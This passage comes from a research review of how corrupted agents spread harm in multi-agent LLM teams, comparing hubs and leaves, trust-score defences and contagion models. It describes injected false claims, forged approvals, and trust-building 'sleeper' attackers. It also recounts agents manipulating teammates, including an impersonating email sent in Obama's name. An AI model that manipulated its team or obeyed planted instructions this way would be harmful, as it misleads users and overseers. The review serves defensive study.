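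Wang attributes the critic's failure to the shared model and calls different models a prerequisite for security. The results don't fully support this. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the attacked models and also one of the two judges, so it was not independent when it rated its own team's plans. But the two judges agreed closely, which suggests that Llama marked down plans as a judge that it had approved as a critic. The critic's task or the material it was given may therefore matter as much as the model. When GPT-5 filled all three roles, its critic flagged 68 percent of the attacked plans, so sharing a model with the team does not always prevent a critic from detecting an attack.

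The proposed remedy is to compare each plan with one written by a different model. This flagged 71 to 89 percent of the attacked GPT-4o plans and all the Llama ones, while asking the original model to criticise its own plan flagged none. But the comparison also flagged every DeepSeek-R1 plan under two of the attacks, even though those attacks hadn't changed that model's plans. Some of the detections may therefore only be due to two models planning differently.

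Other evidence on diversity is mixed. Mao and colleagues found that the orchestrator still preferred the harmful response in 24.0 percent of tasks after receiving a correction from a model of its own family, compared with 3.3 percent after a correction from another family. Gong and colleagues removed wrong drafts and gave the questions to a new model, and found that replacements from the same family helped about as much as those from other families. The replacement's own ability explained most of the improvement.

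### When the sender's label outweighs the report

A top agent may also decide whom to trust before it reads the reports. In Mao and colleagues' study, orchestrators saw a label for each subagent, which could give its model, its tier (a company's strongest model or a cheaper one) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks when the family labels were accurate and in 74.6 percent when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the team did rose from 18.1 to 25.3 percent.

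In the paper's examples, the models change along with their labels, so the labels may not account for the whole increase. With MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 results across the three frameworks, and the orchestrator overlooked fewer risks in all three. But the harm left at the end of the task fell in only one framework and rose slightly in the other two. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three, perhaps because it made the harmful subagent more credible.

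Gong and colleagues found no such effect. They presented the same draft as a teammate's work, as an "unverified tool output" or with no source, and the second agent abandoned right answers about equally often in each case. But that agent always received the draft. In Mao and colleagues' study, the labels could also affect which subagents the orchestrator consulted and what work it gave them, and they had their largest effect on those choices. A top agent might plausibly defer to rank, but neither study tested rank within a team, such as calling one agent the lead engineer and another the assistant. The closest they came was varying a model's tier.

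### Taking permission out of the agents' hands

A sound judgment can come too late to stop a risk from spreading. In Mao and colleagues' study, when all four subagents had reported and a correction arrived before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4 percent of tasks. When the correction arrived after that action, the risk spread in 56.5 percent. One way to address this is to let the agents recommend actions but use ordinary software to control which ones are permitted.

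In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team of this kind. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, a validator reviews the request, and an executor carries it out on a store of emails. Before the executor acts, a program separate from the language models checks for a signed approval, then checks the action against a written policy on which actions are allowed on which data. The test set had 36 legitimate tasks and 24 that the team should refuse.

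When the experimenters replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything, the team carried out all 24 forbidden tasks without the outside check and none with it. The experiment's design guaranteed that the validator's review was bypassed every time, but with the check in place, the validator's approval no longer determined whether a task was carried out. The check's policy blocked the tasks. When the attacker also held the signing key, the signature alone blocked nothing, and the policy alone blocked as much as the two together.

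This result follows partly from the test's design, because the main policy used the same labels that scored the tasks. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a policy written without those labels, and again no forbidden task went through. However, the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks, and the experiment covered one model and 13 types of action.

The outside check can't correct a validator that blocks legitimate tasks. When a retrieved document contained a forged approval, the validator let no forbidden tasks through, but it also blocked 49.1 percent of the legitimate ones. Adding an agent that removed the forged claims beforehand cut this to 7.4 percent. The validator then approved 4.2 percent of the forbidden tasks, but the policy stopped them.

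A policy of this kind can only enforce rules that someone can write down in advance. It can stop an agent from deleting an email, but it can't detect an incorrect program or an unfaithful translation, which is the kind of damage Huang and colleagues measured.

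## How much more does a corrupted central agent cost than a corrupted outer one?

In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent was uncorrupted and every answer had to go through it. If an attacker controls that agent instead, the same arrangement helps the attacker. The most direct way to measure the extra damage is to move the same corruption between the hub and a leaf of a star network, keeping the team the same. Two studies from 2026 did this, and both found that a corrupted hub does more damage than a corrupted leaf. The ratio was just under three in one study and between six and ten in the other.

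### A persistent debater at the hub or on a leaf

Abedini and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to teams of six agents, one of them corrupted. Each agent answered alone, then spent ten rounds reading its neighbours' messages and revising its answer. The corrupted agent argued for the same wrong answer throughout. The questions came from two sets of 100, one testing common sense and the other asking which software tool suits a request. The teams ran on six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the experimenters also varied the uncorrupted agents' personality traits.

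The attacker succeeded in 65 percent of cases when it was at the hub of a star network, compared with 24 percent when it was at a leaf. In a fully connected team, where all positions are equivalent, it succeeded in 33 percent.

Each case is one sound agent answering one question that all the sound agents get right without an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent's answer starts right and turns wrong, whether or not it becomes the attacker's answer. The rate divides these successes by all the cases, including any in which the agent started wrong, so it understates how often right answers changed. For example, if the agent had started wrong in a tenth of the cases, a rate of 65 percent would mean that 72 percent of the initially right answers had changed.

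The three positions ranked in the same order for all six models, but the amount of damage varied a lot. In one setting, a stubborn and persuasive attacker faced colleagues who were moderately stubborn and persuasive. The attacker's success rate, averaged over the three positions, ranged from 9 percent with GPT-OSS-120B to 49 percent with Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model. The five models tested in this setting averaged 22 percent, compared with 41 percent in the main results across all six models and all the traits. The 65 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the model and on how the experimenters prompted the uncorrupted agents.

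The pattern of communication plausibly explains why a corrupted hub does more damage than a corrupted leaf. A leaf receives messages only from the hub, so when the hub is corrupted, each leaf gets ten rounds of arguments for the false answer and no sign that the other leaves agree with it. When a leaf is corrupted, the hub receives its argument alongside four sound ones, and the false answer can reach the other leaves only through the hub.

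This would also explain why adding sound agents is a weak defence against a corrupted hub, since a new leaf connects only to the hub and gives the existing leaves nobody new to talk to. Abedini and colleagues found that enlarging their teams from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, but helped more when the attacker was in a weaker position.

These teams never had to produce a joint answer, which makes the result harder to apply to real stars, where the hub usually decides. A corrupted hub that decides can return any answer, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so 65 percent would underestimate the damage. If a leaf is corrupted, the team's answer depends on whether the hub changes its answer, but the reported 24 percent is an average over five sound agents, only one of which is the hub. If the hub switched on every question and no other agent ever did, the rate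 would be only 20 percent. The 24 percent therefore doesn't show that a hub with the final say would usually resist a corrupted leaf.

### A false claim planted in a supervisor or a worker

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that divide up work instead of debating. It used two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, each arranged as a star with one coordinator and three workers who deal mainly with the coordinator and not with each other. In CrewAI, a manager gives orders, collects the results and then gives more orders. In LangGraph, a supervisor picks one worker at a time, reads its result and chooses who acts next.

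The experimenters corrupted one agent at the start by adding to its system instructions a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then tracked the claim through the logs and counted an agent as adopting it if the agent repeated it or relied on it in its output, but not if the agent mentioned it only to reject it.

When the claim started with the coordinator, it reached every agent in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the adoption rate was 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues don't state how many runs this comparison is based on.

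The figures for workers are strangely low. If the rate is the share of agents that adopted the claim, as elsewhere in the paper, then a worker that used its own planted claim and convinced nobody would produce a rate of 25 percent in a team of four. The LangGraph average is 9.7 percent, so at most 39 percent of those runs can have ended with any agent counted as adopting the claim. For CrewAI, the limit is 64 percent.

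So in many runs the worker that held the false claim apparently never used it. The supervisor may not have called on that worker, and a LangGraph worker acts only when called. Or the worker's role, such as reviewer, may have given it no reason to mention where the data came from. Xie and colleagues conclude that the supervisor controls what passes between workers, which is true of the design. But the low rate doesn't show that supervisors recognised the false claim and stopped it, because often the worker may never have sent it to them.

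### Why is one ratio about three and the other about ten?

| Team | What the rate counts | Leaf corrupted | Hub corrupted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, six agents | Sound agents that switch from right to wrong | 24% | 65% | 2.7 |
| CrewAI, four agents | Agents that adopt the claim | 15.9% | 100% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph, four agents | Agents that adopt the claim | 9.7% | 100% | 10.3 |

Part of the difference comes from how the studies calculate their rates. The debate study excludes the attacker, while the framework study apparently includes the agent that received the false claim. If a corrupted worker always counted as one adopter out of four, the rate for a corrupted hub could be at most four times as high. The ratios of 6.3 and 10.3 are possible only because the corrupted worker often wasn't counted as an adopter. They partly reflect how rarely a worker mentions a claim in its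 instructions, not just how well a star network limits the claim's spread.

The attackers also behaved differently. The debater on a leaf had orders to defend its answer and rebut its peers, and had ten rounds to do so. The worker had a false notice in its instructions but no orders to convince anyone. Time matters more for a leaf than for a hub, because a hub reaches everyone directly, while a leaf must first convince the hub and then wait for it to influence the others. In LangGraph, a claim that started at the supervisor had spread widely by the second message, whereas a worker might get only one turn.

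The main difference between hubs is probably whether they persuade or give orders. A debating hub has no authority over the leaves, which can reject its arguments. A supervisor sets the worker's task, so if it says that the data has moved, the worker has little reason to treat that as an opinion.

The leaves' own knowledge probably matters too. Every debater had answered the question before receiving any messages, and the study used only questions that the sound agents could answer correctly. The workers had no comparable knowledge of where a data source was located. Li and colleagues' customer-service team had the same weakness.

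Team size can't explain the larger ratios, because they came from the smaller teams. Adding agents reduces the effect of a corrupted leaf more than that of a corrupted hub, so larger teams should have higher ratios.

These explanations are inferences, since neither study varied authority, the number of rounds or independent knowledge while holding everything else fixed. An easy first test would be to repeat the debate but introduce the hub as the manager and the leaves as its staff.

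Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that two star networks with the same diagram can respond very differently to a false message. They inserted a single false message at one fixed point in each framework, worded as an instruction that complied with policy, and checked whether the final product contained the error. They used three sets of tasks, with 60 runs each. The error appeared in every LangGraph run and in 31.7 to 51.7 percent of CrewAI runs, depending on the tasks. When they inserted the bare claim without the official wording, the error appeared in at most 11.7 percent of LangGraph runs and 3.3 percent of CrewAI runs. The wording of a false claim can therefore matter as much as its place in the network, and the 100 percent figures for a corrupted hub may be partly due to planting the claim in the hub's system instructions.

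### Corrupting the top of a hierarchy

A star has one level below the hub. Evidence on deeper hierarchies is limited, and the clearest numbers come from a team with only two levels.

In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a team of three "analyzers" that work on a request independently and a "synthesizer" that compares their work and writes the final answer. All four agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model trained to refuse harmful requests. To corrupt an agent, the researchers kept its instructions but replaced its model with a copy that had most of the refusals removed. They sent the team 159 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge whether each final answer was harmful.

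| Corrupted agent | Harmful answers out of 159 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 19.5% |
| Analyzer 1 | 43 | 27.0% |
| Analyzer 2 | 36 | 22.6% |
| Analyzer 3 | 41 | 25.8% |
| Synthesizer | 84 | 52.8% |
| All four | 116 | 73.0% |

With no corrupted agent, the team gave 31 harmful answers. Corrupting the synthesizer added 53 more, while corrupting an analyzer added 9 on average, so the corrupted synthesizer did about six times as much damage. If we compare total harmful answers, including the original 31, the ratio is only 2.1. Each row is a single run, so the differences between the three analyzers mean little, but the gap between them and the synthesizer is large.

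The synthesizer in this hierarchy never sends anything back to the analyzers, so it can't mislead them, and all its damage comes from writing the final answer. The hub in the debates had constant access to the other agents but couldn't decide for them. Access to the other agents and control of the final answer were each enough to make the central agent the most damaging one to corrupt.

The three uncorrupted analyzers still offered some protection. When only the synthesizer above them was corrupted, the team gave 32 fewer harmful answers than when all four agents were. The corrupted synthesizer had lost its tendency to refuse but still had instructions to compare the three analyses. One that was actively trying to cause harm could presumably have ignored them.

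Corrupting the agent that gives the final answer doesn't always do much damage, either. Chen and colleagues also tested a chain of four agents, where corrupting the last one, the decider, added just 2 harmful answers. This may be because the decider mostly confirms an answer that two sound agents have already checked, while the synthesizer has to write a new answer from three separate analyses.

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested a three-level hierarchy that simulates a financial newspaper. A chief editor picks the topic and approves the work. A researcher and an editor report to the chief editor, and each directs its own agents, such as a writer and an image generator. The experimenters corrupted each agent in turn, in this team and four others, and gave it a harmful action to bring about.

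The chief editor was among the most effective saboteurs, along with the planner of a personal-assistant team and the chief executive of a simulated software company. Specialists were among the least effective. The paper counts researchers as specialists, although the newspaper's researcher has an assistant to direct. Being in charge of one branch may not help a saboteur much if the harmful action has to happen in another. This comparison between roles doesn't measure how damage changes from one level to the next. Measuring that would require a team in which the top, middle and bottom agents had similar jobs and the same harmful goal.

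### When the damage is an action

Nöther and colleagues measured harmful actions, such as sending an unauthorised message or putting a security flaw in a program. They left out every case in which the corrupted agent could carry out the action itself, so it always had to get another agent to do it. This avoids the problem in Liu and colleagues' study, where the corrupted orchestrator could change a file on its own.

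One proposed explanation is that the agents in charge succeed because the others expect to receive tasks from them, while a dangerous request from a specialist might seem out of place. This is plausible but untested. The communication links could also explain the result. In the software company, specialists can talk only to the chief executive, so a corrupted tester has to get the chief executive to pass on the request, whereas a corrupted chief executive can give the order directly.

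A corrupted chief executive may also do more damage because it controls when the work ends. Each run stopped when the chief executive announced that the work was finished, or after 50 turns. The corrupted chief executive's instructions let it end the run once it had achieved its harmful goal, so it could keep trying until then or until the turns ran out. A corrupted specialist had to succeed before an uncorrupted chief executive considered the job done.

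One of the paper's example runs shows how an agent in charge can make a harmful action look like part of the job. The goal was to get the newspaper to produce an image of a guru who knows all the answers. The corrupted chief editor chose an article about why investors trust market gurus, then praised the researcher's plan and asked for more attention to the pictures. The request for the image followed naturally from the topic. (The published transcript also labels the editor below as an adversary, so it may not be a clean example of a single corrupted agent.)

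A corrupted specialist can also cause harmful actions, especially when it can directly message an agent able to carry them out. In a travel-planning team where any agent could message any other, a corrupted recommender asked the messaging agent to email Leonardo DiCaprio in the style of Barack Obama. The messaging agent sent the email, signed with Obama's name.

A star network removes that direct line. In tests by Mao and colleagues, every action on the team's files needed the authority of the orchestrator at the hub, so a corrupted subagent had to persuade the orchestrator before it could do any damage. It often succeeded, even when the orchestrator consulted all four subagents.

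*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a corrupted outer agent is as dangerous as a corrupted central one. If an orchestrator accepts one subagent's result without comparing it with anything, whoever controls that subagent controls the output. The paper reports this weakness in 78 recorded runs, or 53.1 percent of those it examined. In its example, however, the orchestrator planned four searches and then answered from memory without doing any of them. The count therefore seems to include missing checks in general, and doesn't show that a corrupted subagent could have taken over half the runs.

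### Is the hub also easier to corrupt?

All of these experiments start with an agent that is already corrupted. A real attacker has to corrupt one first, and a central agent may be harder to corrupt than an outer one.

Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to measure this in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* by planting instructions in the material that agents read. They used a team of six agents that analysed financial documents, in which an orchestrator coordinated agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of attack, each with 50 texts, and counted an attack as successful if the target did something outside its permitted role. They ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

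Attacks aimed only at the orchestrator succeeded 16 to 32 percent of the time. Poisoned documents worked on the retrieval agent 48 percent of the time, and poisoned responses from outside software worked on the code agent 44 percent of the time. These two agents read a lot of outside material, where a planted instruction is hard to tell from ordinary content. The paper still calls the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent because more types of attack target it, not because they succeed more often.

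Paul and Nandy also say that attacks on the orchestrator's coordination do the most damage when they succeed, although they don't measure that damage. They report that attacks succeed 48 percent of the time against the retrieval agent and 16 to 32 percent of the time against the orchestrator. If an attacker has one attempt, a corrupted orchestrator must therefore do 1.5 to 3 times as much damage as a corrupted retrieval agent to be the greater risk. A ratio of ten is well above that range, but the debate study's ratio of 2.7 is below its upper end.

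## What do models of influence predict for hubs, leaves and equals?

In the two studies that moved the same corruption between a hub and a leaf, a corrupted hub did roughly three to ten times as much damage as a corrupted leaf. Those ratios come from teams of four and six agents with particular models and prompts. Predicting the damage in a larger team, or with agents that are harder to persuade, requires a theory of how agents influence each other. Abedini and colleagues took their theory from research on how people change their minds in groups, and Xie and colleagues from the study of contagion.

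### How opinions settle

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published their model of opinion change in 1990. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a mixture of its original answer, its current opinion and the average opinion of the agents it hears. An opinion here is a set of probabilities, such as 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B. Abedini and colleagues write the rule as

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

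| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| bᵢ(t) | Agent i's opinion after round t |
| sᵢ | Its original opinion, before it heard anyone |
| γᵢ | Stubbornness: how strongly the original opinion keeps pulling, from 0 to 1 |
| αᵢ | Resistance to peers: how much of the rest goes to its current opinion, from 0 to 1 |
| wᵢⱼ | The share of its attention that agent i gives to agent j; the shares add up to 1 |

Other papers use the letters differently. *Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (2023) sets out the classic form, in which an agent combines only its original opinion and its neighbours' opinions, and α stands for stubbornness.

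Suppose that in every round an agent gives 20 percent of the weight to its original answer, 60 percent to its current opinion and 20 percent to its peers. It has γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75. Once its opinion stops changing, the 60 percent no longer pulls it anywhere. The original answer and the peers pull equally hard, so its final opinion is half one and half the other. The peers' part is the agent's susceptibility, ψ:

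ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) ÷ (1 − (1 − γ)α) = 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

An agent with no attachment to its original answer (γ = 0) has ψ = 1, however slowly it changes its answer. In a team of such agents, a single attacker that never changes its answer eventually brings all the others to that answer, and its position in the network affects only how long this takes.

### The attacker's share from three positions

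Abedini and colleagues apply the model to the three positions from their experiment: the hub, a leaf, and an equal, meaning any member of a fully connected team. The attacker never changes its opinion. Everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the original opinions, so we can calculate the attacker's share of the team's average final opinion. Here N is the number of agents, w is the attention that a sound agent gives the attacker, and we assume that all sound agents have the same ψ.

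If the attacker is the hub, each leaf hears nobody else, so the attacker supplies a share ψ of each leaf's final opinion. It also supplies all of its own. Averaged over the team, this gives

hub's share = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ ÷ N.

In a fully connected team, a sound agent hears the attacker directly and also hears other sound agents that the attacker has already influenced. If x is the attacker's share of each sound agent's final opinion, then x = ψ(w + (1 − w)x), which gives x = ψw ÷ (1 − ψ(1 − w)). Adding up all the agents gives

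equal's share = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ ÷ (N(1 − ψ(1 − w))).

An attacker on a leaf has to go through the hub. If h is its share of the hub's final opinion, its share of each sound leaf's opinion is ψh, because those leaves hear only the hub. The hub hears the attacker and the sound leaves, so h = ψ(w + (1 − w)ψh), or h = ψw ÷ (1 − ψ²(1 − w)). The team consists of the attacker, the hub and N − 2 sound leaves, so

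leaf's share = 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) ÷ (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))).

Each of the six agents has ψ = 0.5 and divides its attention equally among its neighbours, so an agent with five neighbours gives each one a weight w of 0.2. The last column leaves out the attacker's own opinion.

| Attacker's position | Share of the whole team's opinion | Share of the sound agents' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.58 | 0.50 |
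| Equal | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Leaf | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The success rates Abedini and colleagues measured were 65, 33 and 24 percent. These rates count only sound agents, so the last column is a fairer comparison than the middle one, whose close resemblance to them is a coincidence. In the last column, the hub has almost seven times the leaf's share of the sound agents' opinions, but this ratio depends on ψ. At ψ = 0.8, it is only 2.9.

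An attacker's share of an agent's opinion differs from its success rate, because an agent that ends up 40 percent convinced of the wrong answer still gives the right one. If every sound agent starts out certain of the right answer, an attacker at the hub changes the leaves' answers only if ψ is above 0.5. By the equations above, for six agents with equal attention, an attacker among equals needs ψ above 0.83, while an attacker at a leaf needs about 0.90 to change the hub's answer and 0.91 to change the other leaves'. If susceptibility varies between questions, attacks from the hub should therefore succeed far more often than attacks from a leaf or an equal, which should succeed at fairly similar rates. The measured rates follow that pattern, though this is an inference from the formulas that Abedini and colleagues did not test.

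### What changes in a larger team

With equal attention and ψ still at 0.5, the attacker's share of the whole team's opinion changes as follows.

| Agents | Hub | Equal | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

As the team grows, the hub's share tends to ψ and the other two tend to zero. The hub's share declines slightly because its own opinion counts for less in a larger team, but its share of each leaf's opinion is exactly ψ at any size. The model therefore doesn't explain why adding leaves would make each leaf harder to convince, if it does.

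The limit on an attacker's influence as an equal or on a leaf depends on agents dividing their attention equally among their neighbors. If the attacker kept a fifth of each neighbor's attention as the team grew, its share of the team's opinion would level off at 0.17 as an equal and 0.06 on a leaf. With six agents and ψ = 0.5, an attacker at the hub supplies more than half of the team's opinion. An equal would need two thirds of each peer's attention to do that, and a leaf couldn't do it even with all of the hub's attention.

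An agent can give one neighbour far more attention than the others. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, the agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five sound agents started with the right one. A corrupted leaf argued for a tool called petFood, claiming that this was the messaging tool's internal name and that the tool with "SMS" in its name was a decoy. The hub's belief in petFood rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 in a single round, although its other four neighbours disagreed, and the remaining leaves followed one round later. Under the update rule, a jump that large requires the hub to give the attacker nearly 80 percent of its attention, rather than the 20 percent it would give if it split its attention equally among its five neighbours.

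### Can lower trust stop a corrupted hub?

The hub's formula doesn't contain w. Attention shares must add up to one, and a leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so the hub gets all of the leaf's attention. Telling the leaves to trust the hub less than other peers should therefore have no effect.

This seems to undermine the defence that Abedini and colleagues propose, in which agents give less attention to unreliable teammates. The team's owner occasionally checks each agent's first answer to a question whose right answer is known. Every message then carries its sender's trust score, from 0 to 1, and the agents reading it are prompted to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.

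In the warm-up version, the owner tests the agents on ten questions beforehand and squares each agent's accuracy to get its trust score, which then stays fixed. An agent that got 80 percent right has a trust score of 0.64. In the updating version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner adjusts the scores after a random fifth of the real questions. Under the paper's update rule, an agent that is always wrong falls to zero after seven adjustments, or about 35 questions on average. A third version combines the two.

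The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three positions. The prepared attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up and answers them correctly.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Updating | Warm-up, prepared attacker | Both, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
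| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |

Abedini and colleagues don't break these results down by position, but the averages put an upper limit on the success rate of attacks from the hub. Without the defence, attacks from the hub on GPT-5 mini succeeded 39 percent of the time. With either version of the defence, the average over three positions was 2 percent, so the hub's rate was at most about 8 percent, allowing for rounding. For Qwen3, the hub's rate fell from just over half to at most 11 percent with the warm-up. This calculation is less reliable for Ministral, because the paper's detailed results imply an average of 66.5 percent without the defence, not 49.

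So for at least two models, the defence worked at the hub, where lowering w should have been useless. The likely reason is in the prompts. They tell each agent to rank everyone by trust, including itself. A leaf that hears only a hub with a score of zero then has a good reason to keep its own answer. In the model's terms, the defence lowered ψ. (The paper also states that agents can't see their own scores, so it isn't clear how a leaf would rank itself.)

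Lowering ψ makes agents resist a corrupted hub, but it also makes them resist a sound one that is trying to correct them. Abedini and colleagues present the defence as a way to avoid this trade-off because it singles out the agents that have been wrong, though it can do so only if the scores are right.

The prepared attacker shows what happens when the trust scores are wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B, it succeeded 95 percent of the time on average across positions, so its success rate on a leaf must have been at least 83 percent, compared with 9 percent for a leaf without the defence. A high trust score helped the attacker far more than a central position did. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "sleeper agents" for agents of this kind, which behave well, build up trust and turn malicious when a trigger appears. Continuing to update the trust scores helped against the prepared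 attacker, but with GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS and MiniMax, the team was still worse off than an undefended team facing an ordinary attacker.

### Does the opinion model describe real agents?

The agents argue in ordinary language and report their probabilities after each round, without calculating any of these equations. Abedini and colleagues then looked for the values of γ, α and w that best reproduced the reports. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average report.

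Over ten rounds, R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across six models and two sets of questions. Predicting rounds 8 to 10 from only the earlier rounds gave values from 0.77 to 0.97. Ministral had the lowest values in both tests, and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 had some of the highest.

These are good fits, but the last three rounds may be easy to predict. Opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after the seventh might also do well, and the paper doesn't report how accurate that forecast would be. The researchers also didn't estimate ψ with an attacker in one position and use it to predict the damage from another, which would test the formulas more directly.

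Their results for agents with different personalities allow a rougher test. The researchers told some sound agents to be moderately agreeable and others to be highly agreeable, which should raise ψ. All three formulas increase with ψ, so attacks should succeed more often from every position. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the two sets of questions and two levels of persuasiveness. (The paper's own caption calls this trait stubbornness, but the prompts and the results make sense only if it is agreeableness.)

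| Model | Sound agents' agreeableness | Hub | Equal | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Medium | 71 | 40 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | 100 | 93 | 69 |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 47 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 83 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medium | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 95 | 5 | 6 |

Gemini fits the prediction. With GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS, making the sound agents more agreeable helped an attacker at the hub but hindered one anywhere else, plausibly because these agents sided with the majority. The high-agreeableness prompt instructed them to shift further when several peers agreed. In a fully connected team, each of them heard four sound peers and one attacker, whereas the leaves of a corrupted hub had no majority to follow.

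The update rule has no term for a majority. It can imitate one if the agents give the attacker less attention, but then w depends on the other agents' opinions and is no longer fixed for the team. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) reports a related problem, which is that the model's parameters depend on the input. A value of ψ measured on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

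### When a false claim spreads like an infection

Xie and colleagues ask how many agents adopt a claim, not how far each agent's opinion moves. In each round, every agent that has adopted the claim has a probability β of passing it on to each agent that reads its messages. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. If sᵢ(t) is now the probability that agent i holds the claim after round t, then

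sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))(1 − Πⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))),

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it doesn't. The product is the chance that every neighbour fails to pass the claim on. Sound messages have no effect here, whereas in the opinion model they pull their readers back towards the right answer.

While few agents hold the claim, the rule is close to a simple multiplication. Put the values of aᵢⱼ in a square table, A. Multiplying A by the list of adoption probabilities gives each agent the total for the agents it reads. For some lists, called eigenvectors, this multiplies every entry by the same factor. The largest such factor is the spectral radius, ρ(A). In each round the number of adopters grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the claim spreads if

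βρ(A) > δ.

Xie and colleagues also identify the most dangerous place for a claim to start as the agent with the largest entry in the leading eigenvector, the eigenvector that belongs to ρ(A).

In a star of six agents with links in both directions, the entries are 0.71 for the hub and 0.32 for each leaf. The hub reads five leaves, whose entries sum to 1.58, and each leaf reads only the hub, whose entry is 0.71. Each total is 2.24 times the reading agent's own entry, so ρ(A) is 2.24, the square root of 5. If agents drop the claim 30 percent of the time, it spreads when β is above 0.13. In a fully connected team of six, all the entries are equal, so no starting point is worse than another. There ρ(A) is 5, and the claim spreads when β is above 0.06 at the same drop rate.

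### How far can we trust the contagion model?

To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in teams of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. The model's curves typically missed the observed counts by about 3 percentage points for a star or a chain, 4 for a fully connected team and 7 for a chain with some links back. But the researchers could adjust both β and δ to fit each curve to only four data points. On logs from real attacks, the typical error was 17 percentage points.

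Every simulated agent also started with the same probability of holding the codeword, so the good fits provide no evidence about which starting point is worst.

The model underestimates the difference between hubs and leaves in LangGraph and CrewAI. For their teams of four, the hub's entry is 1.7 times a leaf's, while the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. The entries describe only the early head start. In a connected team where agents never drop the claim, everyone eventually adopts it, wherever it begins. With the values fitted to attacks on LangGraph (β = 0.47 and δ = 0), the model predicts that a claim starting with one worker will reach 71 percent of the team after three steps. In the experiment, workers' claims reached 9.7 percent. That experiment planted the claim differently, but the gap is very large. The model assumes that every adopter tries to pass the claim on in every round,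 whereas many workers apparently never did.

A different weakness of the growth condition is that almost any team with two-way links satisfies it, because the fitted values of δ were all 0.10 or less without a defence. Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that splits messages into single claims and blocks those that contradict confirmed ones. In its strictest mode in LangGraph, the filter cut the share of agents holding the false claim from 80 percent to 4 percent. βρ(A) still exceeded δ, so only the fall in the margin, from 0.65 to 0.07, reflected the improvement.

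The condition fails completely for a strictly one-way chain. A claim can move forward but never return to an agent it has already passed, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth for any β. In the codeword test, however, the claim reached 92 percent of the agents in a chain. Each agent passed it on with a probability of 0.92, which is enough to carry it through four handoffs 72 percent of the time on the first attempt. The claim stops spreading only because there are no more agents to reach. In attacks on the two chain frameworks, LangChain and MetaGPT, the final product contained the error about 95 percent of the time.

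The same problem affects any network without loops, including the team of three analyzers that report to a synthesizer. The condition describes whether a claim can keep growing by circulating, but a claim can ruin a short pipeline without circulating. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The rule for the starting point also needs two-way links. With one-way links, the leading eigenvector shows where claims accumulate. In a one-way chain, its only nonzero entry belongs to the last agent, and a claim that starts there reaches nobody else. To find the most harmful starting point, one has to reverse every link before computing the eigenvector, which in a chain picks out the first agent.

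## Is it worse to corrupt the agent that plans, writes or checks?

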